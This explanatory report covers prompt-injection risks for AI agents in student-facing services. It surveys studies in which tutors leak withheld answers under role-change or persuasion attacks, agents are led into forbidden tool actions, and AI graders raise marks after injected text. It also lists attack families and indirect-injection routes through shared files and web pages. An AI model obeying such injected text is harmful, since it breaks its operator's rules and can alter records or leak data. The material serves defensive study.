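# Prompt-injection robustness of AI agents with tool access in student-facing services

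## How a student-facing agent works and why text can redirect it

Schools, colleges and universities run AI assistants that talk with students and carry out tasks for them, such as looking up a record, opening a submission, messaging a lecturer or moving an appointment. These assistants are agents, meaning language models run in a loop that can call tools and act on the results. Prompt injection is text that makes such a model follow instructions its operator or user did not authorise. A successful injection produces a bad answer in a chatbot without tools, but in an agent it can drop a student from a course or leak a transcript. Anyone evaluating the service therefore has to consider both whose text can reach the model and what actions the model's output can trigger.

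### From a typed request to a completed action

The running example is an invented college assistant with six tools. Any student at the college can sign in to it, including some who are under 18.

| Tool | What the software does | What comes in, or what changes |
|---|---|---|
| Search course pages | Returns passages from the college's course sites | Text by teaching staff, and by anyone else who can post there |
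| Read record | Returns the signed-in student's grades, timetable and status | Private data about that student |
| Open file | Returns the text of an uploaded file | Whatever the file's writer put in it |
| Message staff | Sends a message on the student's behalf | A member of staff reads it and may act on it |
| Book advising | Makes, moves or cancels an appointment | An adviser's calendar |
| Change enrolment | Adds or drops a course, or switches groups | The official record, and sometimes fees or funding |

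The agent's tools for searching, reading and opening bring text in, while those for messaging, booking and enrolling change something outside the conversation. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) draws the same division for agents in general, although its focus is industrial equipment. It describes reading tools as the channel through which an injection arrives and acting tools as the attacker's target.

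The agent is built around a language model, a program that takes a sequence of text, computes which token (a word or a piece of one) is likely to come next, adds it and repeats. The model can only produce text and has no connection of its own to the timetable or the records office. The college, as operator, steers it with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before the conversation. These might tell the assistant to help with courses and administration, to give hints but no finished answers on assessed work, and to change an enrolment only at the student's request.

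Suppose a student asks to move from the Tuesday statistics seminar to the Thursday one, and to see an adviser if that causes a clash.

1. The college's software puts together one long input, consisting of the system prompt, descriptions of the six tools and the student's message, and sends it to the model.
2. The model's output is a tool call: a structured request that names a tool and fills in its details, in this case to read the student's record. Nothing has happened yet. Ordinary software parses the request, runs the query and gets back the timetable.
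3. The software adds the timetable to the input and sends the whole thing, now longer, to the model again. This time the output is a search of the course pages for the Thursday seminar. The software adds the passages it finds.
4. On the next round the output is a call to change the enrolment, with the course code and the new group. The software makes the change and adds the confirmation.
5. With the confirmation in its input, the model produces ordinary prose instead of a call: the seminar has moved, nothing clashes, no appointment is necessary. The student sees this reply and the loop stops.

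The student sees one question and one answer, but the model ran four times between them. The call that altered an official record depended on everything in the model's input at that point, including course-page passages that neither the student nor the writers of the system prompt had read. If one of those passages had contained an instruction, the model would have received it in the same input as the college's rules. Aalto University's *Attacking LLM Systems*, a page from a course for software developers, explains that a read-only search of documentation is much safer than a tool that can send messages or delete records, because such a tool turns a mistake in generated text into a mistake in operations.

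### One stream of text

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes how developers usually mark the parts of a model's input. Markers label each stretch of text with a role, which can be system prompt, user message, the model's own reasoning, its answer to the user, or tool output. The role should determine how much authority the text has. The model should put the system prompt above the user's messages and treat tool output as information, never as instructions. If the scheme worked perfectly, the model would keep to the college's rule on assessed work even when a student asked it to drop the rule, and it would treat a sentence on a course page only as information.

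However, the markers are themselves tokens in the stream. No separate component reads them and stops the model from following instructions in the enclosed text, the way an operating system stops a read-only user from changing a file whatever the user types. The model learned in training to respond to the markers, and learned responses can fail. Developers often add their own delimiters around retrieved text, or a sentence of warning. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes all of these as useful engineering practice but says that none of them creates a hard security boundary.

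Ye and colleagues measured how much role markers affect the way models internally represent text. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role markers and trained a simple classifier (a probe) to tell from the model's internal activity which marker surrounded a passage. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the marker. The researchers then applied the probe to a short conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. With the correct markers, the model's reasoning passages scored an average of 85% as reasoning. They scored 83% with every marker removed and 85% with the entire conversation marked as user text. In that last case they scored only 2% as user text, so how the passages sounded affected the scores more than their labels did. Several other models gave a similar result for text that sounds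 like a user's message but is labelled as tool output, as when an agent reads a web page containing such text.

Information that a researcher can read from a model's internal activity with a probe doesn't necessarily affect the model's behaviour, but there is evidence that confusion about roles does. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack success rate (the share of attempts that achieved the attacker's aim) rose from 2% where the probe measured the least confusion to 70% where it measured the most.

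*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) reports a smaller measurement, on the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1. It measures the statistical distance between the activity that 300 instruction texts and 300 user texts produce in the model. The distance was about 0.61 at the input, peaked at about 0.91 in the eighth layer, and then fell in each later layer measured, down to the last. The model therefore partly separates the two kinds of text, then loses some of that separation before its output. A result from one small model is not enough to support the general claim in the title. The two sets of texts also differ in subject as well as origin, so part of the distance may reflect subject matter rather than authority. Still, both studies find that there is a real but partial distinction, and that it is easily lost.

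It may be possible to mark the distinction between instructions and data more strongly. In an ordinary model, a token has the same numerical representation at the input whether it belongs to an instruction or a document. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes an architecture that rotates the representations of data, so that every token of a document is marked as data, and reports better separation even without dedicated safety training. However, the model's response to this marking is still learned, and a college that rents a commercial model through an interface cannot make the change itself.

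### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

In a direct injection, the person using the agent types the text meant to redirect it. In education that person is usually the student, such as one who tries to talk the college assistant out of its rule on assessed work. An indirect injection is in material the agent reads. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre lists web pages, documents, emails and support tickets as carriers. For example, a student might open a file from a project partner, and a passage in it might lead the assistant to send a message or drop a course. The student did nothing unusual and may not know what caused the action.

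Direct injection became known first. In September 2022 Riley Goodside posted examples in which OpenAI's GPT-3 received a passage to translate and followed an instruction inside it instead. The next day, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, the software developer Simon Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection". He pointed out that developers were building products by joining their own text to the user's, much as careless web developers had long joined user input to database commands. Willison (2025) later acknowledged that someone else had used the phrase online in May 2022. In November 2022 Perez and Ribeiro (2022), in *Ignore Previous Prompt*, studied two forms of the attack on GPT-3: goal hijacking, which replaces the operator's task with the attacker's, and prompt leaking, which extracts the operator's instructions. Simple handwritten inputs were enough for both. Greshake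 and colleagues then studied attacks in which the attacker takes no part in the conversation. Aljumaily and colleagues credit them with characterising indirect injection in applications built on language models.

Both forms still occur. In July 2026 Willison described Håkon Måløy's discovery that when a user drafts a Microsoft Word document from source files, the built-in Copilot assistant may treat hidden instructions in one of those files as part of the user's request. A student who uploads lecture notes and asks for a summary faces much the same risk.

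Jailbreaking differs from prompt injection, though people often confuse the two, as Willison (2024) complained. It means getting a model to break its maker's safety rules, such as the rule against helping to make drugs or weapons. By Willison's definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* quotes, an attack is a prompt injection only if it targets an application that joins trusted and untrusted text. The categories do overlap. Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as an injection when the user's text impersonates a role with more authority.

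The difference matters in practice for schools. A complete solution to a first-year programming exercise violates no model maker's safety policy, and a general-purpose chatbot will write one on request. Only the tutor's system prompt forbids it. A vendor's figures on how rarely its model helps with dangerous requests are therefore poor evidence about answer leakage, where a tutor gives the full solution it was told to withhold. They are no better as evidence about whether a hidden line in an uploaded file can redirect the tutor. *Generative AI product safety expectations*, an early set of official requirements for products in English schools, listed two separate requirements that a buyer needs answers on: protection against users jailbreaking the product to get prohibited material, and measures against unauthorised changes that could reprogram it.

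### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

The name "prompt injection" comes from SQL injection, an attack on websites that is nearly thirty years old. Programs use the language SQL to send commands to a database. If a site builds a command by pasting a visitor's input into a line of SQL, a visitor can type a fragment of SQL and get the database to execute it. Programmers can reliably prevent this with a parameterised query, in which the program sends the command with a gap in it and sends the visitor's input separately. The database never interprets what goes in the gap as a command.

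In 2022, Willison hoped that language models could have separate slots for instructions and data. OpenAI already offered a version of GPT-3 with two slots, but injections in the data slot still worked. By April 2023, he had added a note to his article saying that the idea looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, to implement on the current architecture.

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, its technical director for platforms research. He argues that a database engine inherently handles instructions and data differently, and that a parameterised query enforces this difference. A language model has no such difference to enforce, because there is "only ever 'next token'". In his view, detecting attacks, training the model to prioritise instructions and highlighting the data are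 all attempts to add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. He thinks the comparison with SQL injection is dangerous because experienced web developers who accept it will expect a complete fix.

David C prefers to describe the model as a confused deputy, the security term for a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting on their behalf. Engineers can fix a classical confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" and concludes that operators can only reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack. For an agent with tools, he says the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. At the college, that would mean a stranger or a resentful classmate being able to read a student's record and submit the enrolment form. He writes that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good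 use for a language model.

The argument is weakest in its claim that the problem is permanent. David C says only that a complete fix "may never" come, and work such as *ASIDE* tries to supply the missing distinction between instructions and data. Models have also improved a good deal. Willison, long a sceptic, wrote in June 2026 that the laboratories' training did appear to make injection much harder, though he still would not deploy a system in which an injection could do irreversible damage. In October 2025, Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, had called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem", in a statement quoted in Willison's *Prompt injection* (2025). Both views can be right because training lowers the share of injections that succeed, whereas a parameterised query holds for every possible input. A low share may be acceptable for a search of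 course pages, but it is much less so for a tool that can drop a student from a course the day before a funding deadline.

### Where OWASP ranks the risk

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit foundation whose ranked lists help developers and security teams set priorities. Prompt injection is first in the new edition of its Top 10 for applications that use large language models, published on 3 August 2026 (OWASP, 2026). It was also first in both earlier editions.

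OWASP's first-place ranking of prompt injection reflects the judgement of practitioners. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that a list based on raw incident counts would have left prompt injection out of the top ten. OWASP explains this by saying that security teams work hard to defend against injection, so fewer clean cases reach a public database and the count understates the danger. That may well be right, but the incident record cannot show whether it is, because a serious risk under good control and a minor risk would both produce few incidents.

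Sensitive information disclosure stayed in second place. Excessive agency, which means an application has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its job requires, rose from sixth to third. In the September announcement from OWASP (2026), Michael Bargury of the security firm Zenity called it the risk on which expert judgement and recorded incidents agree most clearly. The three risks combine in the college assistant. Injection gives an attacker a way in, and the assistant's tools and permissions determine whether the result is an odd reply, a leaked record or a cancelled enrolment. OWASP advises assuming that someone will eventually get past the model's instructions, and limiting beforehand what the model can do and what its output can reach.

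### The student as attacker and as victim

In much of the security literature, the user is trusted and the attacker is an outsider. Aljumaily and colleagues, for example, treat the user's request as the only trusted statement of what the agent should do. This only partly holds in education. A student is entitled to ask for a different seminar group, but cannot authorise the agent to provide a finished answer to an assessed exercise or reveal a classmate's grades. The operator therefore has to decide, for each tool, what a student can authorise.

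In the threat model of Maiorano (2026), *Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors*, the attacker is often a student who is short of time before a deadline, wants complete solutions and can use only the normal chat box. The tutor teaches programming, so the model covers the protection of source code, not records or enrolments. Other students use prompt injection to gain marks. *Important You should give me full credits!* (2026), a study of automatic grading, stresses that this is unfair to classmates who did the work. Students using the college assistant may also be tempted to seek access to another person's record, a full course or an adviser's calendar.

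A student who attacks a grading system usually puts the attack in the submitted work instead of chatting with the system. This is an indirect injection, and it deceives the staff member who runs the grader. A rule that treats chat messages as suspicious and files as harmless would miss it.

Students can also be the targets of injection. A classmate can write instructions in a shared project file or course forum, and an outsider can put them on a web page that the agent retrieves. Maiorano leaves indirect injection out of the study, arguing that tutors mostly process students' own questions and usually retrieve only curated material such as textbooks, if they retrieve any. Those reasons are fair for a programming tutor but not for an assistant that opens arbitrary uploads, and Maiorano expects the problem to grow as such systems connect to institutions' learning platforms.

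Many of these users are minors. In England, the product standards in the Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026) have separate sections on security, manipulation, mental health, and emotional and social development. Some safeguards against injection rely on the user to notice a strange reply or read a confirmation box before pressing the button, and a fourteen-year-old may not have the judgement to do so. A pupil who tries a trick that is going round the class is also very different from the criminals that most security guidance is written to stop. A business can close an attacker's account, but a school will usually have to go on teaching the pupil, often with the same assistant.

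## How students talk an agent out of its instructions

A student who wants a finished solution from an AI tutor, or an enrolment change that the rules forbid, usually has only the chat box. Some successful messages openly tell the model to ignore its rules, while others use ordinary persuasion, which is harder to stop.

### Six families of direct attack

Maiorano sorts direct injections against tutors into six families, from the most open to the most disguised.

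| Family | How it works | What it might be for at the college |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction override | Tells the model to drop its operator's rules | A full solution to assessed work |
| Role change | Gives the model a new identity that the rules supposedly do not bind | A full solution, or an action reserved for staff |
| Format tricks | Asks for forbidden content in a form that the rules do not seem to cover | A solution in an unusual layout |
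| Gradual escalation | Starts with acceptable requests and goes further over several turns | A solution in pieces, or a series of small exceptions |
| Prompt extraction | Asks for the hidden instructions | The system prompt |
| Disguised text | Encodes or respells a request so that a filter does not recognise it | Any of these |

Overrides and role changes exploit the role confusion that Ye and colleagues measured, in which a model can treat text that sounds authoritative as if it had authority. A student who extracts the system prompt does not get an answer directly, but learns which exceptions the prompt allows and so what to claim. Gradual escalation is hard for filters to catch because each message can be acceptable on its own. Filters that look for suspicious wording also do poorly against the six families as a whole. One such filter, used alone, let through about 70% of Maiorano's attack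 messages.

*SHAPE* (Zhao, Yu et al., 2026) compared several kinds of attack on large commercial models. The models acted as linear algebra tutors without tools, and their system prompt allowed a direct answer only if the student had already mastered every concept the question needed. Without an attack, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each withheld the answer in more than 90% of the cases where they should have. When the student's message gave the model a new role, GPT-5 withheld it in 74% of cases, Claude Opus 4.5 in 24% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 4%. Encoding the message had much less effect, with all three withholding the answer in 89% to 98% of cases. The researchers suggest that general safety training already covers encoded requests, while the rule against giving answers is specific to tutoring. The three models date from 2025 and have since been succeeded, so these results are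 better evidence of which attacks to worry about than of how a current model would score.

A tutor can also look safe because it refuses too much. When nobody attacked it, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite withheld every answer it should have, but it gave the answer in only 18% of cases where the student was entitled to one. Under the role-change attack, it withheld only 12% of the answers it should have, so a buyer can't judge its safety from the first figure alone.

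*SHAPE* counters these attacks by moving part of the decision about whether to give an answer outside the conversation. A model lists the concepts a question needs, a script compares them with a record of what the student has mastered, and the result determines whether a tutoring agent or an answering agent replies. Against the more damaging of the two main attacks, this method raised the share of answers withheld from 24% to 92% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 4% to 77% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agents still received the attack text, but nothing the student typed could change the record. The method requires a reliable record of mastery, which the experiment assumed was available.

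### Persuasion without a command

A student can also give the tutor a reason to hand over the answer. The student doesn't need to tell the model to ignore anything, so the message contains no command for a filter to detect, and an honest student might send the same words.

Zhao, Knežević and Käser (2026), in *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks*, tested three forms of persuasion. With false context, the student invents circumstances that seem to make revealing the answer necessary or good teaching. With rapport, the student uses trust and praise. With reframing, the student presents the answer as a reasonable step towards something else, such as discussing that answer. They compared these with three blunter techniques: a direct demand, emotional pressure, and a deliberately wrong answer that invites the tutor to correct it.

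The researchers used 240 school-level maths word problems, 60 at each of four difficulty levels. The tutors had no tools. Each tutor's prompt contained the correct answer and instructions to guide the student without ever revealing it. Software flagged any reply that contained the answer's digits, and a judge model then decided whether the tutor had leaked the answer. The judge agreed well with two human annotators, but the comparison covered only 30 tutor replies.

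Across six tutor models, answer leakage averaged 74% under false context, 67% under rapport, 66% under reframing, 64% when the student offered a wrong answer, 50% after direct demands and 47% under emotional pressure. For some models, the gap between techniques was much wider. Qwen-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, leaked in 6% of dialogues when the student demanded the answer and in 71% when the student supplied a false context. An operator who tested that tutor only with direct demands would have greatly underestimated its leakage under other techniques.

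When a tutor leaked, it took about five turns on average under false context and nearly ten under emotional pressure, so a test that stops after two or three messages will miss many failures. Specialised training as a teacher did not help much. Three of the six tutors had it, and their average leakage was between 64% and 75%. One of them, TutorRL-7B, leaked as often as Qwen-7B, the general model it was built on, although it took longer to do so.

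### Why a weak simulated student is misleading

Those comparisons used a fixed set of handwritten messages. A real student reads the tutor's reply and tries something else, so Zhao, Knežević and Käser also had language models play the student. Each dialogue ended when either side gave the answer.

Qwen-32B, acting as the tutor, leaked the answer in only 4% of dialogues with a simply prompted simulated student. This was mainly because the student gave the answer itself in 75% of the dialogues, often after following the tutor's hints. In the remaining quarter, the tutor leaked the answer about one time in six. With the same tutor, instructions and problems, a student model that the researchers had fine-tuned for the task gave the answer itself in 3% of dialogues and got the tutor to leak it in 70%.

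A low leakage rate with simulated students may therefore reflect the students' weakness as attackers more than the tutor's robustness. A vendor who reports such a rate should also report how often the simulated student solved the problem or cooperated instead of attacking. The strongest attacker can also differ between tutors. Meta's Llama-8B leaked in 34% of dialogues with the fine-tuned student but in 52% when it faced a fixed set of messages written by another model.

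The fine-tuned student was also effective outside maths. Qwen-7B leaked answers in 88% of dialogues on multiple-choice questions in philosophy, law, economics and health, and in 88% of those on programming tasks. For programming, the researchers counted a leak only if the tutor's code passed the task's official tests. The tutor often leaked the solution gradually, moving from guidance to an outline and then to fragments of code, which it finally merged into a complete program. A rule against giving "the answer" is hard to apply to such a conversation, because each hint goes only slightly further than the last.

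### Reasoning first, or checking afterwards

The same study tested two defences. In the first, the tutor had to reason about how to guide the student before replying. In the second, one agent drafted the reply, another checked whether it gave away the answer, and a third rewrote it if it did. The table shows the share of dialogues in which the tutor leaked the answer to the fine-tuned student on maths problems.

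| Tutor model | No added defence | Reasons before replying | Checks and rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 34% | 3% | 6% |
| Qwen-7B | 82% | 38% | 61% |
| Qwen-32B | 70% | 3% | 4% |
| Qwen-72B | 80% | 8% | 8% |

For Qwen-32B, either defence removed nearly all the leaks. Qwen-7B still leaked in 38% of dialogues with the first and 61% with the second. Zhao, Knežević and Käser conclude that both methods depend on the model's ability to reason about a reply or repair one. A school that picks a small model to save money may therefore find the defences less effective, even though a small model needs them more. Leaks were also harder to prevent in programming, where having the model reason first cut Qwen-7B's leakage from 88% to 41%, compared with a fall from 88% to 10% on the multiple-choice questions.

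These figures count only leaks. The researchers did not assess the quality of the hints, so a tutor that became vague or unhelpful would score as well as one that taught properly. Every tutor also had the answer in its prompt, but an operator can leave it out.

GPT-5 did far better without either defence, leaking in 4.58% of cases against the fine-tuned student. Size alone doesn't explain this, since Qwen-72B leaked more often than Qwen-32B. The figure also depends on a strict definition of a leak. In one dialogue, GPT-5 told the student that the answer lay in a narrow range of whole numbers, such as between 9 and 11. The researchers didn't count this as a leak because GPT-5 had not stated the answer, though a teacher might well count it.

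The low figure is also hard to reconcile with the role-change result in *SHAPE*, where GPT-5 revealed the answer in about a quarter of cases. The two studies used different problems, attacks and rules. One tutor was never allowed to reveal the answer, while the other could reveal it to a student who had mastered the material. Students can pretend to meet that condition, which might explain part of the gap, but probably not much of it, because GPT-5 still withheld the answer in 92% of cases when students merely pretended to have mastered the concepts.

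GPT-5's low figure suggests that a leading commercial model with a plain rule can resist a good deal of persuasion, though one result on maths problems is weak evidence for relying on it. Being large and commercial does not make a model safe, since Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave way to the role-change attack in most cases. Apart from GPT-5, Zhao, Knežević and Käser tested only open models as tutors, most of them small.

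### Harmful content and cheating

Two other education studies deal mainly with requests for dangerous or dishonest help, which are closer to jailbreaking than to a student coaxing a maths answer out of a tutor.

*EduGuardBench* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models acting as teachers with 801 adversarial prompts. Of these, 125 concerned academic misconduct, such as ghostwriting, invented data and help during an exam. The rest covered topics such as drugs, hacking and political propaganda under an educational pretext. The share of responses that gave real help with the request (the attack success rate) ranged from 27.0% for Claude 3.7 to 81.6% for DeepSeek-V3, with GPT-4o at 42.8%.

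However, much of the attack was in the teacher's own instructions. Each test gave the model a teacher persona whose mistaken belief justified helping, then added the student's request. A student who can type only in the chat box cannot set such a persona, so the rates apply to tutors whose operators have written bad instructions, or to platforms that let users create their own tutors. The risk is still realistic, because well-meaning staff might write a persona that values openness above everything else without realising what it permits.

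*EduGuardBench* is inconsistent on two points. The main text reports that success rates differed significantly between types of request and were highest for academic misconduct, but an appendix analysis finds no significant difference. One caption names Qwen2.5-72B as the safest model at 17.2%, while the full results put it at 56.2%. The finding that larger models were not reliably safer is more credible because it fits the Qwen results on answer leakage. In the reasoning versions of Qwen3, the success rate was 60.4% for the smallest model tested, 75.2% for the middle one and 70.0% for the largest.

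Charles, Curry and Charles (2025), in *Mitigating Trojanized Prompt Chains in Educational LLM Use Cases*, tested gradual escalation in 500 simulated school trials on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In each trial, a supposed pupil asked a chain of three or four questions that moved from harmless to risky. One type of chain used a confused child's moral questions, and the other presented the request as a literary exercise. The researchers rated none of the responses to the lowest-risk prompts as unsafe, but they rated 35% to 63% of responses to the highest-risk prompts as unsafe, depending on the model and type of chain.

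The study's evidence is weak. One response presented as a failure warns that mixing bleach and ammonia produces toxic vapour, which is ordinary safety advice. Another is the opening of a mild satire about a country that banned thinking. The paper reports an overall failure rate of 50% for high-risk prompts, but the figures in its table give about 46%. It also states that neither model flagged the shift to risky content, although the table records moderation in 16% to 28% of the high-risk trials. The statistical test found no difference between models or types of chain (p = 0.93), but the discussion calls GPT-4 more vulnerable. The paper also proposes a detection tool without evaluating it. The study gives schools a reason to test whole conversations as well as single messages, but no failure rate they could use.

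### When the agent can act

When a student talks an AI tutor without tools out of its instructions, the harm falls mainly on the student's own learning and on classmates who did the work themselves. With the college assistant, a student can use the same persuasion to try to trigger a tool call. They might invent a lecturer's approval for a late change of course, which could alter an official record. They might also ask for a sibling's timetable, claiming to act on the sibling's behalf, which could expose another person's data. Either could happen before anyone has read the conversation.

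The closest measurements come from retail. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simulated a retail service whose agent had 33 tools and a written policy. A simulated customer tried to talk the agent into something the policy explicitly prohibited, such as sending a new gift card to an outside email address without the required approval. Keeping the policy secret gave little protection, because the customer could adapt a prepared story to the agent's replies without ever seeing the rules.

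Six models failed in 28% to 48% of these conversations. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, and GPT-5.6 failed in 36%. Failures included both taking a forbidden action and resisting the attack but then not completing the permitted alternative, so the figures cannot be used to estimate how often agents make unauthorised changes. Both kinds of failure would matter at a college. A student who first asks for something forbidden and then accepts the proper procedure should still get help.

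In a second set of tests, the customer completed a legitimate, unrelated task before starting the attack. The average failure rate rose from 39% to 56%, and it rose for every model. Conversation length did not seem to explain the increase, because the two models compared failed less often when the attack was spread over a similar number of turns without the earlier task. Hashemi Rad and colleagues also sent two of the models the full policy again just before the attack. The models' combined failure rate was 50.4% without the reminder and 51.3% with it. The researchers attribute the increase after a first task to the trust it built up. Doing another task first is ordinary in a student service, where someone might move a seminar and ask about a deadline before trying for an exception, and tests that begin with the attack would miss the increase.

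Although the policy was for retail and the customers were simulated, its rules depended on identity, ownership, authorisation and approval, as do most decisions about records and enrolment. Administrative requests are easier to verify than tutoring requests. Software can often check whether a lecturer approved a change or whether a record belongs to the signed-in student, but no database can confirm that a student needs to see the answer in order to learn. The danger arises when the agent accepts a student's word for a fact that the college already has on record.

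### How little of this involves students

Almost none of these numbers come from students. Language models played the attackers in many of the tests, and researchers, or models following researchers' designs, wrote the remaining messages. Maiorano's messages were also synthetic. Charles and colleagues decided against a classroom exercise with volunteers because of concerns about consent, content moderation and child protection law.

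An exception is *SocraticAI* (Sunil and Thakkar, 2025), which describes a programming tutor in use with students. The tutor requires students to structure their questions and reflect on their own attempts before it helps them. Some students tried to get around the reflective prompts or rephrased requests for forbidden solutions. The paper confirms that students do this on a real course, but it does not report how many try, how often they succeed, or whether they stop after a refusal, which a college would want to know.

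Simulated attackers cannot fill that gap. On one tutor, replacing a weak simulated student with a strong one raised leakage from 4% to 70%, and nobody has shown where a class of real students would fall in that range. Most students may never try, but one who finds a message that works can send it to the whole class the same evening, and no simulation described here includes that kind of sharing. None of these studies reports how many times real students tried to manipulate an agent with access to records and enrolment, or how many times they succeeded.

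## How submissions, documents and web pages carry instructions to the agent

An agent can also go wrong on a student's ordinary request if a file, post or web page it opens for the task contains an indirect injection.

### From a shared file to an unwanted action

*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes a typical indirect injection as involving a user with a legitimate task, an agent working for that user, and an outside source that the agent consults. The attacker controls part of the source and doesn't need to be present when the agent reads it. For example, if four students at the college are writing a group report in a shared file, one of them could add a passage addressed to AI assistants.

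1. The passage sits in the file, perhaps for weeks, and does nothing.
2. Another member of the group uploads the file to the college assistant and asks for a summary and a list of what is left to do.
3. The model's output is a call to open the file, which is exactly the call it should make.
4. The software adds the file's text to the model's input, so the passage is now in the same stream as the system prompt and the student's request.
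5. The model computes its next output from all of this. The passage may distort the summary, or the output may be a call that the student never asked for, such as a message to a lecturer or a dropped course.
6. The software carries out the call with the signed-in student's permissions. The classmate who wrote the passage never needed that student's password.

Nothing unusual happens before the fifth step, so the college cannot prevent the attack by watching for odd requests from students. It can limit what the agent reads, choose a model less likely to follow instructions in that material, or have separate software block the resulting tool call.

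*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites a vulnerability that Maloyan and colleagues documented in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. Text in a project's files, including the documentation of borrowed code, could make the agent run an attacker's commands during routine work. The same conditions would exist in a computing course where students open each other's projects with such an assistant.

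### Who can write what the agent reads

According to the same survey, the attacker only has to place text somewhere the agent will look. Many people at a school or college can do that.

| Writer | Where the text goes | How an agent comes to read it |
|---|---|---|
| The student | An essay, code file or form | A grading tool opens the submission |
| A classmate | A forum post or shared file | Another student asks for a search or a summary |
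| A member of staff | A course page or exam question | A student asks for help with it |
| An outsider | A web page or email | A student uploads it, or the agent can browse or read mail |

Outsiders already put instructions for AI systems on the open web. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the Common Crawl archive and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages. Site operators had written about 81% of them. Another 18% were in material that platforms host for others, such as job advertisements, and only 1.8% were in comments and posts by ordinary users. Many of the injections were meant to protect a site's content from AI systems, detect bots or improve something's reputation, so they were not aimed at the person using the agent.

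The researchers also ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models processed pages containing injections. Compliance was highest, at 8%, for smaller models that received the page as plain text. It was between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input kept the page's structure, which suggests that a search tool that converts pages to plain text may increase compliance.

These low figures are only partly reassuring for a college. The search relied on about 4,000 known phrases and would miss an injection that was worded differently. It also covered only public pages, whereas a classmate would probably post one in a course forum behind a login.

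Staff also write such text, usually to catch cheating. TechSpot's *Professor's invisible prompt trap catches 32 students cheating on their midterm* (2026) describes how Jason Gibson, a history professor at Alcorn State University, hid white text in a midterm question. Students who pasted the question into a chatbot and submitted the response unread handed in essays containing a word from the hidden text. In a video quoted by AfroTech, Gibson said that 32 of 35 students in two classes failed part of the exam this way. The students had pasted the hidden text into their own messages, so the chatbots had little basis for treating it as untrusted.

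*Integrity Shield* (2026) presents a tool for instructors that alters an exam PDF so that it looks the same to a person but affects how an AI assistant reads it. A college that runs its own assistant therefore can't assume that official course material is free of injections. An alteration meant to trap cheats could also mislead a student who is using the assistant as the course allows. The University of Oregon's *AI Countermeasures and Accessibility* warns that hidden-text traps already catch disabled students, who may not read a page as its author expected.

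### Submissions that ask for a better mark

Most measurements from education concern grading, where a student adds text to an answer in the hope that an AI grader will raise the mark. Academics have tried something similar with the reviewers of their own papers. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*, Nikkei Asia found 17 preprints with hidden instructions for AI reviewers to be favourable.

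The most detailed test is the automatic-grading study *Important You should give me full credits!*, by Li, Filippov and colleagues. They used five models to grade answers to 30 questions in artificial intelligence, essay writing, chemistry and earth science, with 100 real student answers to each question. They assumed the attacker was a student who submits once, sees only the final mark, doesn't know the model or the marking criteria, and adds the same text to every answer.

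The researchers tried three types of attack:

- handwritten instructions to the grader
- instructions that another model wrote and then revised according to the marks they earned
- a long series of false grading examples, which accustom the grader to generous marking without giving it a command.

On average across graders and question sets, 56.9% of attempts raised the mark. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, gave a higher mark every time it received handwritten instructions, with an average gain of 40% to 83% of the mark range, depending on the questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most resistant grader. Attacks using either kind of instruction succeeded against it less than 10% of the time, but false examples raised its marks in 20% to 72% of attempts.

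An attempt counted as a success if the mark rose at all. Models can give the same answer slightly different marks each time, so some successes may be ordinary variation. The researchers graded each answer five times and averaged the results, but they did not report how often marks rose for unaltered answers. Another check suggests that this variation was small. Adding a warning to the grader's prompt changed the marks of ordinary answers by less than 1% on average, and by the paper's definition that figure would include random changes in either direction.

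The size of the gain shows the harm better than the success rate does. With a warning in place, false examples still raised the marks GPT-5-mini gave in 73% of attempts, but the average gain was only 12% of the mark range. A gain of that size could move a student across a grade boundary, but it wouldn't earn a distinction for a blank submission.

Li and colleagues tested two defences. One added warnings to the grader's prompt, telling the grader to treat the student's answer as untrusted and keep to the official criteria. The other was PIGuard, a guard model that classifies text as safe or suspicious before the grader sees it. The table shows the share of attempts that still raised the mark.

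| Grader | Handwritten instructions, with warning | Handwritten instructions, with PIGuard | False examples, with warning | False examples, with PIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 54% | 6% | 73% | 15% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56% | 22% | 56% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3% | 1% | 40% | 16% |
| Qwen3-4B | 23% | 4% | 84% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95% | 7% | 73% | 18% |

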